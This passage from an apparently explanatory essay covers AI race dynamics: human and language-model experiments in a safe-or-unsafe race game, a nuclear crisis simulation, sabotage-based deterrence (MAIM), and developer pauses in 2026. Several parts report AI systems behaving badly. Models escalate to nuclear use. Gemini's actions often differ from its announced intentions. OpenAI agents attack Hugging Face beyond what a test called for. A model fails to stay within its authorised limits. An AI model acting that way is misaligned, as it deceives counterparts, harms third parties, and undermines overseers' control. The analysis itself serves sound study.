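Being behind has a clear effect in the expected direction only after both players have chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates point the other way. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations finds no significant effect of race position.

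Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start. This can hide a real tendency for others to take risks when they fall behind. Accounting for each player's first choice removes part of the problem and makes the estimated effect of being behind stronger. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the models of desperate laggards by Roussel and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues.

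### Four strategies

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players follow one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players make the same choice every round. The other two types copy the opponent's last move after the first round, in which Conditionally Safe players choose Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe players choose Unsafe.

Always Safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels, because an opponent who expects this can gain by choosing Unsafe once, taking a half-step lead, and playing Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this opponent finishes first and takes only a 10 percent risk of losing the whole prize. The opponent's expected payoff is 99 units, compared with 59 from a safe tie.

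At 10 and 60 percent, every equilibrium uses only the two strategies that begin with Unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind throughout, loses the race and so never faces the setback. Over nine rounds, this player earns 16.6 units, while the winner's expected earnings are 11.8.

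The researchers then simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. If β measures how strongly earnings influence them, a player switches to a strategy that earns D units more with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βD)).

With β = 2, players almost always copy the better strategy, so nearly all choices are Unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and almost none are at 90 percent. Real participants behaved very differently. The model matches their choices only if β = 0.01, at which players copy a strategy that earns 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, and if players also often switch strategies at random. The model explains why conditional players might start with Unsafe, but it fits the data mainly by assuming that people respond very little to what they earn. It also leaves out race position.

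### Small stakes and a private risk

A participant could lose a few pounds at most, and the session took about 20 minutes. People may gamble more freely with £2 than a chief executive would with a company, or a government with a country. But the prize in a real race is far larger too, so we can't tell from the small stakes which way the results are biased.

The kind of risk matters more. A setback in the experiment took money from the player who caused it and harmed nobody else. A cautious participant could always avoid it by playing Safe or by losing. In a race that might end in a shared catastrophe, losing offers no such protection, which is why Tan's players launch early. People who chose Unsafe more than half the time when they could protect themselves might choose it even more often when they couldn't. But they might also hesitate to endanger others, which this experiment didn't test.

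The participants were also strangers, with an average age of 28, who played one race and could not talk to each other. In Khan's arms race experiment, messages between partners had a very large calming effect. Heads of AI companies can talk to each other, face each other for years, and answer to boards and investors. Founding such a company may also attract people who are unusually willing to take risks, so the weak effect of risk preference among ordinary participants doesn't show that it has a weak effect among founders. The finding most likely to carry over is that people answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, since this requires no unusual taste for risk.

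### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Five were smaller models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han, so the study extends their experiment and is not an independent check on it.

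Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ran from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. For the other five models, Pham and colleagues also report rates over whole races at each maximum risk:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
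| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The paper's subtitle attributes "extreme policies" to frontier models. Pham and colleagues never define the phrase, but it fits two of their results. Two of the Gemini models chose Unsafe in every round at 10 percent risk. The models also varied much less from race to race than people varied from one another. When the team sorted human participants into four groups by style of play, 39 percent were cautious starters, 50 percent began aggressively and then tended to reciprocate, and the rest were split between two smaller groups. The same sorting classed 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's players as cautious starters, but almost none of the Gemini models'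 players.

The comparison exaggerates how much the models differ from people. Several hundred different people took part, but each model's 60 or more players were the same system answering nearly the same prompt, much as if one person had played 60 times. The models also differed from one another, which is as striking as how uniformly each one played.

An extreme policy can also be sensible. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its average of 33 percent implies that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60 percent risk either. According to the table of earnings above, two players who could make a binding agreement would follow the same policy. The results don't show whether the model worked that out or arrived at the policy some other way.

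The language models also differed in what they reacted to. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each population to predict its next choice, and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices were related more to its position in the race. These percentages are rough because, when Safe and Unsafe choices counted equally, the statistical models predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance and GPT-5-nano's no better than chance.

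Instructions mattered far more than any of this. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relationship with Unsafe play. The two results aren't comparable, because the researchers measured an existing trait in people but told the models how to behave. The models' results do suggest that an AI agent's recklessness in such a race would depend heavily on its owner's prompt.

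### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, though only with the two small OpenAI models. In 180 races, the share of Unsafe choices was as follows:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players increased. The experiment is a poor test of whether more competitors make a race safer, which theorists dispute, because adding players also changed the payoffs. With five players, each player loses 0.2 units in a round where everyone chooses Safe and gains 0.8 in a round where everyone chooses Unsafe.

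Position had no consistent effect either. When the prompt didn't mention attitudes to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time in the lead and 33 percent in last place, a pattern that resembles a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described a bold executive, the figures were 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because players who take more risks tend to move into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

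It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The team tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on the story that accompanied the rules. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the prompt gave the same rules with a different story. If larger models are similarly sensitive, their choices in a laboratory game are weak evidence of what they would do in another setting.

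### Models in charge of nuclear weapons

A race game has only two moves and no threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave language models more options by having them lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

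At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

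Gemini came closest to following Nixon's madman theory. In its written reasoning, it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with more than 70 percent for the other two models. Opponents trusted it less, and it won four of its twelve games against other models, the worst record of the three. However, part of this behavior came from the instructions, which described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable.

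GPT-5.2's behavior changed more with circumstances than the other models' did. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. When the game had a fixed last turn, it won six out of eight, sometimes by escalating suddenly after many restrained turns. Its opponents had expected its restraint to continue. A fixed end also removes the fear of later retaliation, which is why cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' repeated race weakens as AGI gets closer.

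Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of the deadlines can't be separated from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one story, the model learned that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that it had to strike first to survive. In another, defeat meant the regime would be destroyed, and the prompt included the statement that "all options must be considered".

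The rules rewarded escalation too. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. The gravest nuclear threats also counted for less until somebody had used a tactical weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. Several prompts included a warning that the country would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. So the absence of concessions may mainly show that the models were trying to win. No people played under the same rules, so we can't tell whether they would have been more restrained.

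Payne replies that all three models faced the same rules and still behaved very differently, so the design can't explain everything. That is a fair answer for the differences between models, but not for the high level of nuclear use they shared. The change in GPT-5.2 matters for testing, because a developer that tested such a model only in crises without a deadline would have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous.

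## Deterring an AI project by threat of sabotage

In Tan's race, players launch early because they can't stop a rival from launching first. A government might be able to stop a rival by damaging its project before it is ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would do this, and that the prospect of sabotage could discourage all of them from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

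### Who threatens whom

The main players are the United States and China, and each threatens the other. A rival close to superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and cause a shared catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states would rather disable such a project than wait to see which happens. A government that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to start it.

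The threat applies to bids for dominance, not to ordinary AI development. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. A state that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

Sabotage would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage and covert interference, such as degrading a developer's training runs. Open cyberattacks would follow, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

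To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, recommend that governments explain the steps in advance, keep talking about which projects they would attack, and accept inspections of data centres. They also advise states not to protect their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also makes it a condition that destabilising AI stay in the hands of "rational actors". But it considers leaders who would accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and such leaders may be rational in the game theorist's sense. Whether a threat would stop them depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

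### When the threat works

Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds. Sabotage succeeds with probability s and costs the state K, while stopping voluntarily is worth zero. (In Tan's model, s was the chance that a system is safe.) The state goes ahead when

(1 − s)G > sK,

which means when s is below G/(G + K). This is the earlier threshold V/(V + L) with sabotage in place of an accident. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and the calculations do not come from the works on MAIM.

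With G = 10 and K = 20, the threat deters the state once s, the chance of successful sabotage, exceeds one third. A reckless leader might put K at only 5, perhaps because other people would bear most of the damage, and would be deterred only if s exceeded two thirds. If s is 0.6, the ordinary leader stops, while the reckless one goes ahead and expects to gain 4 − 3 = 1.

Another leader might feel the full K = 20 but believe that s is 0.2 when it is really 0.6. This leader expects to gain 8 − 4 = 4 but would lose 8 on average. Small acts of sabotage could correct the mistake. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that sabotage works one time in ten and a 20 percent chance that it works six times in ten, which averages 0.2. A single successful attack should raise that average to 0.4, enough to make the leader stop. The same attack would not change the reckless leader's decision,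 because that leader already knew that s was 0.6.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published a month after the proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. It must be a step the unwanted project cannot avoid, and others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The threatening state needs both the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the prospect of harm or gain must influence the other side's decisions. That last condition doesn't require perfect rationality. Caution may even help deterrence, since many governments would refuse a gamble that looks good on average if it could lose them a huge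 investment or start a war. But MIRI expects fear or ambition to make some leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails because the first state to build AGI would take everything. The formula supports this when the prize, G, is large enough. With K = 20, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a project must exceed 33 percent if G is 10, 83 percent if G is 100, and 98 percent if G is 1,000. The article places both powers in what Tan called the suicide region.

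The advantage of building advanced AI first may be smaller than it seems. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China has stayed only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. They add that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate against a more advanced rival. A commenter on the article replies that a short delay could become a large gap in ability if AI progress accelerated, and that stealing a model counts as sabotage under MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) because it narrows the gap.

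*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it has no project. K should therefore count only the loss that sabotage adds beyond the loss from halting. If that is just the money spent in the meantime, worth perhaps 0.5, a state with G = 10 is deterred only when s is above 95 percent.

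Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing. That state must spend money protecting its project, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate shows others what it intends. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. The reply is reasonable, but much of it defends sabotage as a way to slow a rival, which achieves less than deterring it.

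Fear of the rival also makes a state harder to deter. Suppose a state expects to lose B if it doesn't succeed, because its rival may win. It then goes ahead when (1 − s)(G + B) > sK. With G = 10 and K = 20, the threshold rises from 33 to 43 percent if B = 5, and to 60 percent if B = 20. A state is therefore easier to deter if it is confident that it could sabotage its rival too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that stability requires both sides to have enough ability to watch and sabotage each other.

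### Leaders whom no threat will stop

Deterrence by punishment raises K, while deterrence by denial raises s. An ordinary leader responds to either, but a committed type goes ahead whatever K is. Once a leader has decided to go ahead, only a higher s makes the project less likely to succeed.

The table compares two policies when G = 10. Under the first, sabotage works only 20 percent of the time, but the attacker adds wider reprisals that would mean a loss of 60 for an ordinary leader. Under the second, sabotage works 90 percent of the time and that leader's loss is only 2. The reckless leader feels a quarter of either loss.

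| Leader | Weak sabotage, heavy punishment | Reliable sabotage, light punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Doesn't try | Doesn't try |
| Reckless | Tries, and succeeds 80% of the time | Tries, and succeeds 10% of the time |
| Committed | Tries, and succeeds 80% of the time | Tries, and succeeds 10% of the time |

An observer who had met only ordinary leaders would think that the two policies worked equally well.

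Punishment has another weakness here. It normally works by convincing a state that even success would leave it worse off, but a state that built superintelligence might be strong enough to prevent any punishment. This is why K appears in the formula only when sabotage works.

Denial is also temporary, because a committed builder will try again. If each attempt fails nine times in ten, the builder has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and needs ten attempts on average. If each attempt takes a year, sabotage this reliable delays the builder by about a decade. The reckless leader who faces s = 0.6 would need only two and a half attempts on average. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, and hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a system of verification.

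MIRI considers denial the more stable form of deterrence but doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough. A government that found sabotage unreliable would be tempted to add attacks on non-AI targets. That would move it towards the more dangerous policy in the table, which is also the one that fails against reckless leaders.

### How reliable sabotage could be

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy targets. The most advanced models need equipment worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily bury them. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

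MIRI is more sceptical of sabotage. A developer that notices interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are also spread over many sites and owners. In tabletop exercises where people play governments in an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI's author had yet to see it halt either. The sample is small and the results depend on what the organisers assumed about sabotage, so the exercises are better evidence of how people expect such a conflict to go than of how it would go.

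Any estimate of s must also allow for projects that nobody finds. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could hide data centres underground or spread the computing over many places, and that rivals may misjudge even a visible project. If rivals find a project half the time, and sabotage then works nine times in ten, s is only 45 percent, so a committed builder would succeed more often than not. This would still deter the leader who loses 20, but not the one who feels a loss of only 5.

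Inspections are the proposed remedy for secrecy, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with the espionage they already do and move to verification later, for example by tracking where chips are. Starting with espionage avoids the circularity only if spies can already see most of what matters. It helps least against a leader determined to build in secret, who would presumably refuse inspections too.

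Speed raises a similar problem. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could produce superintelligence before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose rivals have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a recursion and stopping it.

| Length of the recursion | Chance that rivals stop it |
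|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% |
| 1 month | 20% |
| 2 months | 36% |
| 5 months | 67% |
| 10 months | 89% |

With G = 10, a recursion that takes two months is slow enough for the threat of sabotage to deter the leader who loses 20. The recursion must take about five months for the threat to deter the leader who feels a loss of 5, and more than ten months for sabotage to stop a committed builder nine times in ten. A recursion slow enough to deter ordinary leaders may therefore be too fast to deter or stop reckless ones.

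### Red lines that a rival can creep across

AI research becomes automated little by little, so no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state takes steps too small to justify an attack until it has what it wanted. MIRI adds that models improve at many things at once. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can make it more capable after training in ways they did not foresee.

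Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people, is distinct enough to serve as a red line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce rules that contain vague words such as "reasonable".

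Vague red lines deter cautious leaders, who stay well short of anything that might cross them. A reckless leader is more likely to treat the uncertainty as room to advance, so vagueness works least well on the leaders who most need restraining. The absence of attacks on the power grid is also weak evidence that such lines work, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. These are easier to monitor and block, and an early line leaves time to respond. However, states would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states agree on earlier limits with wider safety margins, so the disagreement is partly about how much AI progress to sacrifice.

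### More than two states

If only the United States and China can build superintelligence, each has one rival to watch. With more builders, even reliable sabotage becomes inadequate. If sabotage works nine times in ten, five committed states making one attempt each have a 41 percent chance of at least one success, the same as a single builder making five attempts. Terrorists and other small groups pose another problem because many have little that a government could threaten. For them, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies chiefly on limiting who can obtain advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities.

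A project is more likely to be stopped when more rivals can sabotage it. If two rivals each have an independent 60 percent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. But the state they attack may not know which rival was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney count this as a weakness of MAIM, since AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who did it, because sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. They are right about the deterrent effect, but a victim that blames the wrong country could still start a war with it.

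Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to sabotage if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

### The reckless saboteur

Most discussion of MAIM focuses on the danger of a leader who builds advanced AI despite the threat of sabotage, but a leader who carries out the threat too readily may be just as dangerous.

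Suppose a government suspects that a rival is about to achieve superintelligence, and thinks the suspicion has a probability q of being right. Letting a real project succeed would cost the government D. A strike stops the project with probability s, and its expected cost, mainly the danger of war, is W. Striking is worthwhile when qsD > W, or when

q > W / (sD).

This is a tipping point like Ellsberg's critical risk. With D = 100, s = 0.6 and W = 30, the government strikes only if it is more than 50 percent sure. If a reckless government puts the expected loss from war at 10, it strikes when it is 17 percent sure.

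Intelligence about AI will often fall between those figures. Imagine that one in twenty of the projects a government watches is about to start a recursion. Its spies notice 90 percent of the real attempts but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. Because harmless projects are much more common, an alarm has only a 32 percent chance of being correct. The cautious government responds to an alarm by looking for more evidence, while the reckless one strikes, and about two thirds of its strikes hit harmless projects.

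False alarms also give states less reason to hold back. As with leaders thought mad, a threat works only if the target is much safer when it complies. If the reckless government strikes after every alarm, and 60 percent of its strikes work, a state that goes ahead loses its project 54 percent of the time and one that holds back loses it 6 percent of the time. With G = 10 and K = 20, going ahead is worth −6.2 and holding back −1.2, so the threat still deters. But if only 40 percent of strikes work, both choices are worth −0.8, and any more false alarms would make going ahead the better choice. Weak sabotage and poor intelligence together therefore undermine deterrence much more than either does alone.

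Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND commentary's warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They argue that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. In the example, if inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 to 1 percent, 83 percent of alarms would be correct. Even the reckless government would then rarely strike a harmless project. But inspections don't help against a saboteur who wants to attack anyway and uses the alarm as an excuse.

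### Escalation and preventive war

The threatened state can in turn threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. As in brinkmanship, the side that fears war less has the advantage. A threat of retaliation raises W, so it restrains a cautious saboteur more than a reckless one.

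Mazarr doubts that a limited attack is possible. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. If he is right, only the lower steps of sabotage are credible, and MIRI expects those merely to delay a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute escalation to the technology. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, that sabotage in response is self-defence, and that rational states without cooperative arrangements would end up in conflict anyway. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that states do attack projects they fear, but they are weak evidence of how two countries with large nuclear arsenals would behave, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

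Political scientists call an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND's report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reaches the same conclusion. As Clark (2025) summarises it in *Import AI 430*, the danger depends on how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to D, s and W. A leader who is sure that war will come eventually has a low W, because striking now adds little to the losses the leader already expects.

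Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This complicates MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage by states that are behind is supposed to restrain the leader. A leader with AGI might use sabotage mainly to keep the others from catching up. The finding is a judgement based on analysing scenarios, since no state has yet faced this choice.

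Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology itself. According to the passages Clark quotes from the RAND report, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting lead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because convincing leaders that AI is immensely powerful could make them more careful with their own projects but also more willing to bomb someone else's.

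### Whether to protect AI projects from attack

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack, rather than relying on mutual vulnerability. Mazarr, also at RAND, would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's projects, better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and preparation across society for AI-related disasters. He argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are unhelpful because MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliating afterwards.

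Protecting a project lowers s for everyone who might attack it, whatever their reasons. Using the earlier figures of D = 100 and an expected cost of war of 30 for the cautious government and 10 for the reckless one, the consequences are as follows:

| Chance that a strike works | A committed builder succeeds | A cautious government strikes if it is this sure | A reckless government strikes if it is this sure |
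|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% of the time | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 40% of the time | 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% of the time | Never | 50% |

The second column assumes that rivals always notice the builder. It is safer for projects to be vulnerable to sabotage if the main danger is a reckless builder, and protected if it is a reckless saboteur. In the bottom row, rivals no longer respond with sabotage to an alarm that is right 32 percent of the time, but a committed builder usually succeeds. The threat would not stop an ordinary builder either, because with K = 20 and G = 10, deterrence requires sabotage to work at least a third of the time.

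The choice also depends on whether a single project could be decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. D would then be much smaller. If D were 20, even the reckless government would need to be 83 percent sure before striking a project it had a 60 percent chance of stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about recursion. Mazarr concedes that leaders might act on fear of a sudden leap even if none was coming.

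Protecting an AI project only partly could be worse than protecting it fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers projects that have become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage but remain exposed to missiles. Covert attacks would then be useless, and a frightened government would have to choose between doing nothing and an open act of war. A cautious government might do nothing, but a reckless one would have no milder option to try before attacking openly.

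## Pauses and pledges by AI developers in 2026

A company that fears a careless rival can match the rival's speed, slow down alone, or ask for a rule that binds them both, but it can't threaten sabotage, as a government might. The leading American developers did some of all three in 2026.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in 2023. The company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had safeguards to match. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

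Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Polborn's model is similar in that the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone.

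Its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
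| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing about delay |

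The last row, which is inferred from the others, covers the situation that matters most here. The second row shows how easily Anthropic could end up in it, since one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. If there are four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, the chance of getting it about all four is only 41 percent.

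A Substack essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has given up hard commitments, though it credits the company for being open about it. A personal defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the old promise was weaker than it looked, so competitors never had much reason to rely on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

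### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for the attack. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

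His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competition law may forbid some of this without government help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

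Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators unilaterally. It made no unilateral commitment to slow down, which is consistent with its February policy. Amodei prefers to use regulation to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day later he said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also reports support from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over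 safety and security concerns.

Some of this support came from employees of AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 of them urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. But agreeing that everyone should slow down doesn't commit anyone to anything until somebody proposes a limit.

### Pauses at OpenAI and a White House accord

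The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks after its agents behaved in ways the company did not intend. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

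OpenAI didn't make these pauses conditional on what its rivals did. This is consistent with the models of racing, because those models concern a shared catastrophe. When a company's agents break into someone else's computers, the lawsuits, investigations and loss of customers fall mainly on that company, so it has a selfish reason to stop even if its rivals carry on. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to dangers that would harm mainly themselves, but weaker evidence of how they respond to dangers that everyone shares.

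On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models, appoint an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

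### Why developers race in Gan's model

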